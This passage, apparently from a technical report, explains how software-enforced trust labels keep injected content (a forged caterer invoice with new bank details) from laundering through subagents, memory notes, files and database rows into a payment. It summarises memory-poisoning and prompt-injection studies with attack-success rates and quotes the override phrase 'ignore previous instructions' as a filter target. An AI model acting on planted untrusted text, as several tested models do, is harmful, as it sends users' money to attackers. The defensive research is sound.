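Telling a model who wrote a text adds more text to its context, and the model may give that statement less weight than the style of what follows. The label therefore has to be in software outside the model, which no wording can change. That software already has the information it needs, because it makes every model call and assembles every context. For a subagent that reads items d₁ to dₙ, including its tool descriptions, the rule is

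ℓ(report) = ℓ(request) ⊔ ℓ(d₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(dₙ),

where ℓ(request) is the label of the orchestrator's context at the moment it wrote the request.

The first term is easy to forget. Suppose the orchestrator has read the caterer's emailed invoice and asks a payment subagent to send $1,840 to 7731. The subagent starts with a new context that doesn't contain the email. If the application labels every new context T, the payment goes through. This is *laundering*, in which untrusted content loses its U label because a model passed it on in its own words. Under the rule above, the request is U, so the subagent's context is U from the start and the payment is blocked.

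The reports that subagents return need the same care. The application can label a subagent's summary of the invoice as U and keep it in a variable, as FIDES does with a quarantined model's answers, so that the orchestrator's context stays T.

A subagent can serve as the quarantined model in this design only if it has no tools. In OpenAI's beta feature, subagents share the root agent's tools, so a subagent that reads the invoice could request the payment itself. The application therefore has to check subagents' tool calls against the same policy as the orchestrator's. The 2025 Model Spec makes the model responsible for keeping subagents within the limits the user agreed to. Software can enforce much of that restriction by giving each subagent only the tools it needs for its part of the task.

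The application also shouldn't ask a model to label its own output. An orchestrator that has read a hostile email might label its output as based only on company records, and the next program couldn't detect that the label was false.

Marking sources clearly in the context is still sensible, and role probes might eventually help too. Ye and colleagues raise the possibility of comparing the role a probe detects with the role the application assigned, and flagging a mismatch before the model writes anything. This requires access to the model's internal state, so only the host or a company running open weights could do it. Like an influence score, such a warning should be used only to add checks.

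### When a model can rely on its own reasoning

Reasoning is useful only because the answer follows from it, so if model output has no authority, it is hard to see how a model could act on its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that a model trained to distrust anything that resembles reasoning would have to distrust its own. Attackers could still search for forgeries that the model accepts, and the model would use some of its capacity to check itself. People who read the reasoning could also no longer expect the model to act on it. Similarly, a model that guards against theft by distrusting every request to upload a file will refuse some requests that its user really made.

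The join shows when reliance is justified. Let C be the context and r the reasoning the model generated from it. Then r has the same label as C, and an answer based on both has the label

ℓ(C) ⊔ ℓ(r) = ℓ(C) ⊔ ℓ(C) = ℓ(C).

Genuine reasoning therefore gives nobody new influence over the answer, because anyone who could have shaped r could already have shaped the answer through C. If an outsider wrote r, however, the label is ℓ(C) ⊔ U = U, even when everything else in the context is trusted.

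So a model can safely build on its reasoning, as far as integrity goes, if the host (the software running the model) can verify that the model generated r from C. The host can verify this when it produces the reasoning and the answer in one uninterrupted run. If the reasoning leaves the host and a customer's application sends it back later, the host must check that nobody changed it, for example by using a signature it attached earlier.

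None of this makes the reasoning correct or raises its label. If the assistant reasons about the emailed invoice and concludes that the caterer has changed banks, the conclusion is U. The assistant can use it to write a better summary for the clerk, but it should carry no more weight in the payment call than the email itself.

The equation also stops applying once the reasoning moves to a different context. An orchestrator that has read only company records has a T context, and a subagent's reasoning about the invoice would expose it to the sender's influence for the first time. The reasoning therefore has to keep its U label when it moves, as do notes that an agent saves for a later session.

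A developer can apply these rules even to reasoning it never sees. OpenAI withholds the full reasoning of some models and may provide only a summary, partly because the reasoning may contain content that breaks OpenAI's own rules. The developer can still compute the label, because it depends on what went into the context, not on what the model wrote. OpenAI may also insert system messages that the developer cannot see, so the developer may not know all of C. The part it doesn't know comes from OpenAI, which should already appear in the label as the model's supplier.

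## Keeping labels on an agent's memory and files

Many agents have a *memory*, a store of short notes that the application saves in one session and adds to the model's context in a later one. A model usually writes these notes by condensing a conversation into facts and preferences worth keeping, a step called *consolidation*. Any note the assistant writes after reading the caterer's invoice is U, but a check on the payment call weeks later can use that label only if the application stored it with the note.

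### How a note launders the invoice

Suppose the application stores only the text of each note:

1. The clerk asks for a summary of the day's mail. The assistant reads the invoice, so its context becomes U.
2. When the session ends, a model condenses the conversation and writes "Caterer's new account ends 7731". The application saves the sentence without a label.
3. Three weeks later the clerk asks the assistant to pay the caterer. The new session starts with a T context, and the application adds the saved note to it.
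4. The model sees no email and no outsider, so it treats the note as something the company knows. It requests a payment of $1,840 to 7731, and the payment call finds nothing labelled U.

The invoice needs no hidden instruction for this to work. A plain line giving new bank details is enough.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often consolidation loses the source of a claim. They built 350 pairs of conversations, with each pair sharing a claim. In one conversation the user states the claim, and in the other it comes only from a source that should not authorise an action, such as a tool result. They tested seven note-writing prompts, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems, on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations of prompt and model, some notes wrongly presented claims from unsuitable sources as having the user's backing; the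 remaining combination saved none of those claims. On average, the models dropped 74.0% of the claims from unsuitable sources, saved 8.2% with the source intact and saved 17.8% with the source lost, so about two-thirds of the claims they saved had lost their source.

Filters that look for suspicious wording do little here, because the model has already replaced the attacker's wording with its own. A note recording a genuine change of bank would read exactly like the one about 7731. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the small open model Qwen2.5-14B wrote notes from hostile material, including 30 attacks designed to be indirect. With no defence, 93.3% of those attacks later caused an unauthorised action. The rate was the same with a filter for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and with a broader filter for web addresses, payment terms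 and similar content. On another test set, built from 726 recorded AgentDojo runs, the broader filter cut attack success from 100% to 51.8% but also blocked 22.7% of legitimate actions.

### A rule that rewriting cannot add trust

Xu and colleagues' own defence, PPMF, stores each note's text along with its source, a trust level, a history of its transformations, risk labels, and a flag for outside material. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The platform sets the level based on the channel the material arrived through, so a model can't change it by writing "confirmed by the user" in a note.

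The central rule concerns each claim q in a note:

trust(q) ≤ min { trust(o) : o is a source that supports q }.

This scheme ranks better labels higher, so it combines labels by taking the minimum, which serves as the join. A label can rise only through an endorsement that the platform has recorded for the same user, target and type of action.

When the agent requests a tool call, ordinary code finds the notes that supply its arguments and uses the lowest trust level among them. Looking something up requires only external material, and opening a saved workflow requires user history. Sending, deleting, paying or changing a password requires user confirmation. A payment to 7731 would rest on an external note, so PPMF would block it. A confirmed note about the caterer's phone number would not help, because it doesn't support the account number. If the code can't determine which note supplied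 an argument, it uses the lowest level among all the retrieved notes.

PPMF blocked every attack in the main tests and allowed every legitimate action. But each legitimate action already had a confirmation on record, so these tests don't measure how often a real user would have to supply one. When Xu and colleagues deleted the source from 20% of records, attacks still failed, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions succeeded. When they forged confirmations on 10% of records, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The checks added about 0.15 milliseconds per case in one trial.

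PPMF is also less strict than FIDES in that it checks only the notes behind a call's arguments, whereas FIDES bases the call's label on everything the planner has read. Under PPMF, a hostile note could therefore persuade the model to pay the right account a second time.

### Labels that the model sees but nobody enforces

A cheaper option is to print the label beside the note and leave the decision to the model. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a note and a later task that required it, and varied how much the note revealed about its origin. These are the averages:

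| What the model saw | Forbidden actions taken | Permitted actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim with the worst label of any source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

When the models saw only the claim, they acted equally often whether or not its source justified the action. Describing the source helped only a little, but an explicit label helped a lot. The exception was GPT-5.4 mini, which still took 33.1% of the forbidden actions when the claim was correctly labeled.

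Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, compared displayed and enforced labels on six models from four companies. Each model ran a simulated back office for 60 sessions, five times over, and met 150 planted items in outside documents. Some were false account numbers or contacts, and others were standing instructions to copy material to an outside address. Up to 40 sessions later, the user made a request that depended on the same topic. There were three conditions:

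- **No defence.** Notes carry no source, and a newer value replaces an older one when the application merges notes.
- **Labels shown.** The software labels every note and shows the label to the model, but blocks nothing. A merged note takes the worst label, all the sources and the earliest expiry date of its parts.
- **Labels enforced.** Trusted and untrusted notes never merge, and a value the user stated outranks any other. An action that would use an untrusted value needs the user's confirmation, which turns the value into a trusted one.

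The first three columns of figures below give the share of planted items that caused a wrong action. The last three come from runs without an attacker and give the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: shown | Attacks: enforced | Completed: no defence | Completed: shown | Completed: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
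| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Without a defence, most of the variation came from what the models chose to save. Llama saved something from every planted document. The other five models saved something from only 34 of 290 bluntly worded documents ("Ignore the earlier setting"), but they did so much more often when the documents stated plain facts, up to 37 of 50 times for GPT-6 Luna. A keyword filter on new notes made no difference for any model.

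When the model saw both a note labeled trusted and one labeled untrusted, and used one of them, it chose the trusted note in all 990 cases. When it saw only untrusted notes, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on them, but Terra did in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349. A company could test whether its current model acts on untrusted notes, but an update might change the result, so the software should enforce the label at any sink that requires T.

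The remaining 5% for Llama came from the simulated user, who approved one in ten bad confirmation requests. When the user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15%. Real users may well be careless. *Flowsh* cites an Anthropic report that people approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

### The price in questions and forgotten facts

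Suppliers do change banks, and they often announce it by email. Motwani's simulation included 15 legitimate facts that arrived only in outside documents. With enforcement on, each required one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it. A run without attacks had 105 requests, so these exchanges affected 14% of them, and every model completed the other 86% without help. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, not on how often it uses them. Models that follow the labels send the user an open question. Llama never does, so the software had to request about ten confirmations per 100 tasks.

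Careful models did worse when the labels were shown but not enforced, because the software merged trusted notes with untrusted ones. Suppose the clerk tells the assistant that the caterer's account is 4402. At the next consolidation, the software merges this with the untrusted note about 7731 and labels the result U, with an early expiry date. The model sees that the note is untrusted and asks the clerk again. When labels were only shown, 80 of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user concerned something the user had already supplied. Under enforcement, which keeps notes with different labels separate, the user never had to supply the same detail twice.

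Expiry also removed useful facts. Untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions, and enforcement added one to four percentage points to the share of requests for which the needed fact was missing.

These figures come from a synthetic workload with a simulated user who always knows the right answer. The planted texts were fixed templates, so an attacker who adapts to the defence would probably do better against the undefended and label-only agents. The system also marked all of the simulated user's answers as trusted. A real clerk who is asked for the caterer's account might open the same email and read out 7731. The payment program should therefore still take bank details from the vendor record, not from the agent's memory.

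### Labels on files

An agent that can run shell commands can also launder text through a file. The assistant might convert the invoice to text with one command and, in a later session, run a script that reads the result. *Flowsh* gives each command one label:

ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(servers contacted).

Every file the command creates gets this label, and every file it changes gets the join of this label and the file's old one. Flowsh stores the label in the file system's record of the file, so the label survives a restart and applies under any name the file has. A later command that opens the file takes on the file's label, even in a new conversation.

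The shell cannot write these labels. If a command tries to set one, Flowsh replaces it with its own. File changes stay in a temporary layer until the command finishes. Flowsh then applies them if the policy allows, or asks the user to accept or reject them together. Flowsh has to check network requests before they leave, because nobody can recall them.

The tracking is deliberately coarse. Opening a file counts as reading all of it, and if the monitor can't determine what a command opened, the command gets the most restrictive label. In tests where the attacker took complete control of the model's output as soon as the model read planted text, none of 40 attacks succeeded, even with nobody available to approve actions. The agent completed all 18 runs that needed only trusted data but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Whole tasks took 17–34% longer than in a permissive sandbox.

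Programs outside the sandbox can change or drop the labels. The administrator chooses a default label for files that arrive without one, and U is the safe choice.

### Checking a whole plan that uses stored results

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses almost the same example as the one here, in which an agent saves an invoice on Monday and the user asks it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". To find the right record, the planner has to know what is in the store. But if it reads the stored text, any instruction planted there on Monday could still take effect.

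Their system, SPA, splits each stored result into a value, a label and a description. The planner sees only the description, which it wrote before any tool ran, such as "account number from the caterer's invoice". Like CaMeL, SPA writes its whole plan in advance. Its planning language is limited enough that a checker can follow the labels through every step before anything runs. For Tuesday's request, the plan would retrieve the account and pass it to the payment tool. Retrieving the account restores its U label, but the payment tool requires T, so the checker rejects the plan before the first step. The planner isn't told why and can't try again, because repeated attempts could lead it to an unsafe plan that happens to pass.

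Planning from descriptions worked well. With label checks off, the agent retrieved the right earlier result in 95.4% of the cases where one had been stored, and it completed 62.5% of tasks on a version of AgentDojo spread over several requests. Showing it the stored values raised completion only to 65.9%. Label checks reduced completion much more than hiding the values did, from 62.5% to 35.3%. This is partly because SPA sets one requirement for all of a tool's arguments, so the caterer's words in a memo line would block a payment just as the caterer's account number would.

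The test gives little evidence of how much those checks helped. Attack success was already only 0.3% without them, compared with 0.2% with them, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of delayed injection.

### Writing and merging notes

The application should create a record like this whenever the assistant saves a note:

| Field | Entry for the note about 7731 |
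|---|---|
| Text | "Caterer's new account ends 7731" |
| Label | U |
| Sources | The emailed invoice |
| Parent notes | None |
| Writer | The assistant, with the model's name, version and supplier |
| Time | Date and session |
| Confirmation | None |
| Expiry | The date after which the application stops using the note |

The software that assembles the model's context should fill in every field of a note except its text. The note's label is the join of the labels on everything the model had read when it wrote the note, including older notes. In Zhan and colleagues' last experiment, a model picked the message that best supported each note, and a fixed rule turned that message's role into a label. Forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero. This result is encouraging for labeling old notes that have no label, but 0.6% of notes got a more trusted label than they should have, with no attacker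 trying to fool the model.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each record so that any change is detectable. A signature alone would not stop laundering, because the assistant really did write the note about 7731. In the paper's tests, signatures without a list of parent notes stopped one of three families of attack, and adding the list stopped all three.

Consolidation needs particular care because a model may read a whole day's conversation at once. If the invoice is part of it, the cautious rule makes every note from that day U, including what the clerk said about 4402. The last row of Zhan and colleagues' results shows this effect, with the models taking hardly any forbidden actions but also hardly any permitted ones. The application can avoid this by sorting the material before a model reads it. One call condenses only the trusted messages into T notes,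 and another condenses the untrusted ones into U notes. A separate call for each outside document would be better still, because each note would then have a single outside source.

The same separation should apply when the application merges notes. It can combine two U notes about the caterer into one, with both lists of sources and the earlier expiry date. It should never merge a U note with a T note, or replace a T note with a U note, however recent the U note is. If the two conflict, as 7731 and 4402 do, the application should keep both and tell the clerk.

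Each time an agent rewrites or summarizes expiring material, the new version should keep the original expiry date. Motwani also tried expiring only word-for-word tool output, which made no difference for any model because the assistant's own notes did not expire.

### Withdrawing a hostile source

Suppose the caterer says it never changed banks, so the invoice was a forgery. The application needs to find everything made from it. If it has kept the fields above, the sources of a note m are

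sources(m) = documents read directly ∪ sources(parent notes),

and it must withdraw every note whose set contains the forged invoice. It can do so in four steps:

1. Block the invoice, so that the assistant cannot read it again and write the same note.
2. Mark every affected note as withdrawn and stop retrieving it. MemLineage keeps the original entry in its log and adds a signed marker with the reason, so an investigator can still see what the assistant believed and when.
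3. Rebuild any note that also had sound sources, using only those.
4. List the payments, messages and files that relied on the withdrawn notes, and have a person review them.

At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. Without labels, 67–93% of the planted items that the models had saved stayed in memory, because the notes had no record of their source. With labels, none remained. Motwani did not count how many legitimate notes were also removed, but each label covered a whole session, so a genuine fact from the same session as a hostile document would have been removed too.

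Files need the same treatment. The label U alone does not show which document a file came from, but Flowsh accepts any set of labels that has a join and a most restrictive value, so a company could use lists of sources instead.

### Signs that the labels have failed

If U notes become T notes and no confirmation explains the change, the store is laundering. MemLineage's rule could allow this. It scores how strongly each older note influenced a new one, and passes on the U label only if the score exceeds a threshold. Ouyang and Hou modelled a chain of rewritings in which the score at step k is 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1), so the first five scores are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. When no older note scores above the threshold, MemLineage marks the new one as trusted by default. Ouyang and Hou note that a company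 can reverse this default. It can also count every note the model read as a full influence, which is the ordinary join.

The opposite failure is a store where almost nothing is usable. The clerk has to answer the same question repeatedly, nearly every new note is labeled U, and the payment call rejects requests based entirely on company records. The likely causes are consolidation that mixes trusted and untrusted material, or records that have lost their source.

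A low rate of successful attacks can hide either problem. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, notes written by a small model led to a wrong action in only 8.3% of attacks, yet 99.0% of the notes presented outside material as the user's own. A more capable agent might act on those notes later. The company should therefore test the labels directly. It can email the assistant a harmless invented fact and have the clerk state another in conversation. After the memory has been consolidated several times, it can check that the fact from the email is still labeled U and the clerk's is still labeled T.

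## Recording the origin of model-written values in databases

More programs use the assistant's row about the invoice, output (d), than use its memory notes. Reports include it in their totals, other tables join to it, and a later payment run may read it. Ouyang and Hou point out that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run. For any of those later programs to check the label, the database has to store the label with the value.

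### Columns that a model fills in

Several database vendors, including Snowflake, BigQuery and Databricks, now sell functions that call a language model from inside SQL (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*). An analyst can use a single query to count the rows in a table of emails and have a model add a column with each email's category. Researchers have built similar systems. LOTUS, introduced in *Semantic Operators* (2024), lets a programmer filter, join or rank rows by a condition written in plain English. Palimpzest takes a description of the desired result and works out how to produce it, and DocETL does much the same for pipelines that process long documents.

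The table lists the main operations and what the model reads in each call when nothing has been optimised.

| Operation | Snowflake | LOTUS | One model call reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new value for each row | AI_COMPLETE | sem_map | One row |
| Keep or drop each row | AI_FILTER | sem_filter | One row |
| Match rows from two tables | AI_JOIN | sem_join | One row from each table |
| Summarise many rows | AI_AGG | sem_agg | A batch of rows, then the summaries of batches |
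| Rank rows | – | sem_topk | Two rows |

Once a program saves a model's output, nothing distinguishes it from other data, so the word "catering" looks the same whether a clerk typed it or a model guessed it. In *Cortex AISQL*, a description of Snowflake's system, Liskowski, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that later steps can group and filter by a category the model chose as they would by any other.

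The query text also doesn't show which model produced a value or which rows that model read. To save money, Snowflake can send most rows of an AI_FILTER to a small model and only the uncertain ones to a large model, so different models may have judged two rows in the same result. It can also speed up a join by giving the model a list of candidates from the other table to choose from. The model then reads many rows in one call, and malicious text in one row can affect matches that don't involve that row.

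Rerunning the query later does not establish where a value came from, because vendors update the models behind these functions. Liu and colleagues could not store the correct answers for their benchmark, so they had to rerun the reference query each time they tested a new query.

### How databases trace ordinary values

Database researchers have studied provenance for more than two decades. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) summarises the three usual kinds. *Where-provenance* is the table, row and column from which a query copied a value. *Why-provenance* is the set of input rows that produced an output row. *How-provenance* also records how the query combined those input rows.

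How-provenance works like algebra. Each input row gets a symbol. The database multiplies symbols when it joins rows, and adds them when different combinations of rows lead to the same output. Let i be the row for the emailed invoice, and suppose the caterer has two purchase orders, p₁ and p₂. A query for suppliers with both an invoice and a purchase order returns the caterer once, with the annotation

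i × p₁ + i × p₂.

Replacing a row's symbol with 0 shows what happens if the company withdraws that row. If i is 0, the whole expression is 0 and the caterer drops out of the result, but if only p₁ is 0, the caterer stays because the term i × p₂ remains.

We can use the same expression to answer other questions by giving its symbols and operations other meanings. These can come from any *semiring*, which is a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey the usual rules, but not necessarily subtraction or division. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) lists several semirings that databases use. In the lineage semiring, both operations are set union, so the caterer's annotation becomes {i, p₁, p₂}. This applies the rule for combining writer sets to rows. The why semiring keeps the alternatives separate, as {{i, p₁}, {i, p₂}}.

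The usual rules matter because databases rearrange queries for speed. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the rearranged query yields the equivalent of i × (p₁ + p₂). This multiplies out to the same expression as before, so the record does not depend on how the database ran the query.

Recording alternatives separately can also justify a better label. Suppose a query lists every supplier that appears on either the company's approved list or an invoice. The caterer is in row v of the list and also on an invoice, so its annotation is v + i. Setting i to 0 leaves v, which means the caterer would have appeared without the outsider's email and can safely be labeled T. The lineage set {v, i} would have made it U. This reasoning applies only to whether a row appears. A total that includes the invoice's amount is still U.

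### What a model call hides

All of this depends on the database carrying out each step by known rules. When a query calls AI_COMPLETE, the database can record which rows it sent to the model, but it has no rule that connects the words in those rows to the words that came back. The cautious solution is to count every row it sent as a source, which amounts to the join. For a summary of 1,000 emails, that record is correct but leaves a reviewer with 1,000 emails to check. The summary may also contain something from the model's training that is in none of the emails.

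Filters cause a different problem because a provenance record cannot be attached to a row that is missing from the results. If a hidden line in an invoice causes AI_FILTER to treat the invoice as paid, the list of open invoices will omit its row.

### Finding the sentences behind an answer

Lin and colleagues built BLIP, a system that looks for the evidence for a model's answer after the model has given it. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it can be added to an existing system. The work grew out of a project with journalists who extract facts, such as the names of officers who used force, from about 1.5 million pages of police records.

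Let T be the text, Q the question and L(T, Q) the model's answer. A selection P of sentences from T, kept in their original order, is a *verifiable provenance* if

L(P, Q) ≡ L(T, Q),

where ≡ means that the two answers are equivalent. For fixed answers such as postcodes, an exact comparison is enough. Otherwise another model judges, and in the authors' tests such judges were right about 94% of the time. The selection is *minimal* if removing any single sentence changes the answer.

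Removing sentences one at a time from a whole document is too slow. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, it took more than two hours and over 100 times the cost of asking the question. BLIP therefore works in two phases. In the first, it splits the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by similarity to the question and answer, and adds blocks until the model gives the original answer again. If that takes too many blocks, it switches to a binary search. In the second phase, it removes sentences from the remaining text, starting at the end. For longer passages, it tries to remove one sentence, then two, then four, and returns to one when a removal fails. It stops after a full pass that removes nothing.

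Suppose the caterer's email has 40 sentences, and the model has extracted the account ending 7731:

1. BLIP makes 20 blocks of two sentences. The top-ranked block contains sentences 13 and 14, which are about a change of bank. With only these, the model cannot give an account.
2. BLIP adds the next block, sentences 23 and 24. Sentence 23 contains the account number, so the model answers 7731 and the first phase ends.
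3. Without sentence 24 the answer is still 7731, so BLIP drops it. Without sentence 23 the answer changes, so BLIP keeps it. Sentences 14 and 13 turn out to be unnecessary.
4. A second pass removes nothing, and BLIP returns sentence 23.

A clerk now has one sentence to read instead of 40. The next table gives results for the recommended version of BLIP with GPT-4o-mini, on 500 question-document pairs from each dataset. Finding the evidence costs more than asking the question, so doing both more than doubles the total cost.

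| Dataset | Material | Share of the text returned | Cost, as a multiple of asking the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | Scientific papers | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| NL_DEV | Wikipedia | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| CUAD | Legal contracts | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research | 11.3% | 1.2 |

The returned sentences reproduced the answer every time because the method accepts only selections that do. When Lin and colleagues instead asked a model to point to its evidence, the sentences it named reproduced the answer 65% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 74% for GPT-4o. Choosing the most similar tenth of the text reproduced the answer at most 78% of the time.

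Two further datasets, with 100 questions each about films and restaurants, are a harder test because the correct rows are known. BLIP always selected all the correct rows, and for 96–100% of questions it selected nothing else. In a small study, eight people rated the usefulness of its evidence 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity.

Sentences that reproduce an answer do not always support it. If the question is when a paper appeared, an entry in its reference list with the same year will reproduce the answer. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so BLIP could return the single number 3 as evidence for that average. When the model's answer is wrong, BLIP finds the text that led to it, which may help a reviewer notice the error.

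BLIP also should not raise a label, even if every sentence it returns is trusted. Suppose a company file lists two accounts for a supplier, one current and one closed, and a line planted in an email gets the model to choose the closed one. BLIP can reproduce that answer from one sentence in the file. The sentence is genuine, but the outsider who planted the line chose which sentence the answer would rest on. Answering again from all the trusted documents avoids this, because the outsider has no part in selecting them.

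### An invoice table built for a recall

Zheng and Yang (2027), in *TrajectoryDB*, propose storing each model judgment with its input, the supporting records, the model and the criterion it applied. The database can then find the judgments to redo when a source changes or a new model replaces the old one. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, studies systems in which a model decides between conflicting facts, and proves in a formal model of a database that reliably replaying a decision requires a log of the call, including the prompt, the model, its settings and the tools. None of the deployed systems Wang audited keeps such a log.

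For the invoice table, the extra columns could look like this:

| Column | Entry for the caterer's invoice |
|---|---|
| row_id | inv-2207 |
| supplier, amount, account | caterer, $1,840, 7731 |
| label | U |
| model_version | Name, version and supplier of the model that wrote this row |
| prompt_version | extract-invoice, version 14 |
| input_ids | doc-512 (the email), po-318 (the purchase order), and anything else in the context |
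| endorsement | Empty; otherwise the column endorsed, the rule or person, and the time |

The application fills in everything below the third line, for the same reason it labels memory notes. The prompt version matters because a faulty instruction can spoil rows even when all their inputs were clean.

Now suppose that the table has 1,000 model-written rows when the company learns that doc-512 is a forgery. The assistant had been handling the mail in batches, and this email was in its context while it wrote 30 rows. One describes the forged invoice and 29 describe other suppliers' invoices. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, this query finds them:

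```sql
SELECT row_id
FROM invoice_facts
WHERE 'doc-512' = ANY (input_ids);
```

Other tables may contain rows made from those 30. If every such table has the same input_ids column, and a view called all_outputs combines them, a second query follows the chain to its end:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE affected(id) AS (
    SELECT 'doc-512'::text
  UNION
    SELECT o.row_id
    FROM affected a
    JOIN all_outputs o ON a.id = ANY (o.input_ids)
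)
SELECT id FROM affected;
```

As with memory notes, the company should mark these rows as withdrawn instead of deleting them. *TOKI* does this with a column that separates current rows from audit rows, which ordinary queries skip.

### Joins and averages that used the rows

Suppose a report joins each invoice to its delivery records, and each of the 30 affected invoices has three deliveries. The report then has 90 affected rows, and the second query finds them all if the report saved its inputs. The query can't find rows that are missing from the report. For example, if the forged email caused the assistant to misspell another supplier's name, the join would have found no match and produced no row. The company therefore has to correct the invoice table and rerun the report, not just remove the 90 rows.

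An average over the table depends on all 1,000 rows, so its label is U. Say the average invoice was $2,000, for a total of $2,000,000, and the 30 rows account for $120,000 of that. Leaving them out gives

$1,880,000 ÷ 970 ≈ $1,938.

This is not the right answer either, because 29 of the invoices are real. The assistant has to extract their amounts again, each from its own documents. In the meantime the company can work out how wrong the average might be. If code rejects any amount outside the range from $0 to $5,000, then 30 wrong amounts can move an average of 1,000 by at most

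30 × $5,000 ÷ 1,000 = $150.

A bound on the average may be good enough for a budget forecast, but it doesn't protect the payment call, which can still send $1,840 to a thief because of the single row about the caterer.

Summers and colleagues describe FlowGuard, a system that enforces such labels inside the database. Every table can have a column called "sanitized", which is false by default for anything a user or an agent writes. FlowGuard rewrites each query to remove any output row that depends on unsanitized data. This policy would also remove the average. A simpler policy added almost no time to most queries in a standard test set, because FlowGuard checks the rule without building the full provenance record.

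Setting "sanitized" to true is an endorsement. Summers and colleagues suggest matching the text against a pattern as one of the checks for this, but that check would not be robust. FlowGuard also examines only one query at a time, so untrusted data that reaches a prompt through a series of queries remains an open problem.

### Labels on cells, rows or whole tables

A single label for the whole table takes the least storage, but one outside email then makes all 1,000 rows U. With a label on each row, only the rows whose inputs included outside material become U. With a label on each cell, a payment program can use a purchase order number that ordinary code copied into the row, even though the account beside it came from the email, but a table with eight columns then needs 8,000 labels instead of 1,000.

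Finer labels are useful only if the database can determine which inputs shaped which value. *AgentKernel* (2026) discusses the choice between coarse and fine labels for agents' memories. One label for a whole session never misses an influence but soon marks everything untrusted. Separate labels for each item are more practical, but they rely on matching items to sources correctly, and an attacker can write text that obscures which source an item came from. *KathDB* (2025), a database design with built-in lineage, records origins by row only for functions in which each output depends on one input row. A model classifies the functions, so a misclassification would produce a false record.

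When one model call fills a whole row, every cell has the same inputs and should get the same label, so one label for the row is enough. Labeling individual cells becomes useful when the application fills columns separately, for example when code copies the order number and the model reads the email only to write the memo line. A company could reasonably label rows by default and add cell labels for the two columns that a payment depends on, the amount and the account.

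### Values the model can select but not invent

A provenance column describes a value that the model has already written. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which a program may write only values from an approved source.

Their example is an agent that compiles bibliographies from DBLP, a public database of computer science papers. The model acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language whose compiler checks the *type* of every value, meaning what kind of thing it is, before the program runs. The developer provides three functions:

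- `dblpSearch` returns the identifiers of papers that match a query.
- `dblpFetchBib` takes an identifier and returns the paper's entry, with the type `Trusted Bib`.
- `appendToBibFile` adds an entry to the file, and accepts only a `Trusted Bib`.

The code that creates a `Trusted Bib` is private to the developer's library, so a program the model writes can sort the entries, filter them or choose the earliest, but it cannot turn its own text into a `Trusted Bib`. It also cannot use Haskell's ordinary command for writing files, because the program must have a type that permits only the three functions and pure calculation. If a program breaks either rule, the compiler rejects it before it runs, and the model gets the error message and tries again.

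Zhou and colleagues compared this agent with an ordinary one with a web search tool, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both. Over 100 topics, the ordinary agent got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while the restricted agent got them wrong in none of its 925.

In the invoice assistant, the payment function would accept only a value of type `Trusted Account`, and only a lookup in the vendor record would return one. That would stop the model from paying 7731, whether it had copied the number from the email or made it up. The model could still choose the wrong supplier's account, by mistake or because of a planted line, so the payment program should also check that the account belongs to the supplier on the purchase order.

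The design does not help with outputs that do not exist until the model writes them, such as a summary or a yes/no answer. Zhou and colleagues use ordinary labels for these, and the system completes fewer tasks, as is usual with such labels. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, with no attacks and Claude Opus 4.7, their system completed 18 of 21 tasks without label checks and 10 with them. CaMeL completed five with its checks on. When the team forced the part of the agent that read planted text to obey that text, the label checks stopped all 735 attacks on each of four models. Without the checks, up to 42% of attacks succeeded.

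### Document stores that fill with machine-written text

Many assistants answer questions by searching a collection of documents and adding the best matches to the model's context. Models now write some of those documents, including meeting summaries, help articles and reports. The search ranks documents by relevance, regardless of who or what wrote them, so a model's summary can rank above the document it summarises.

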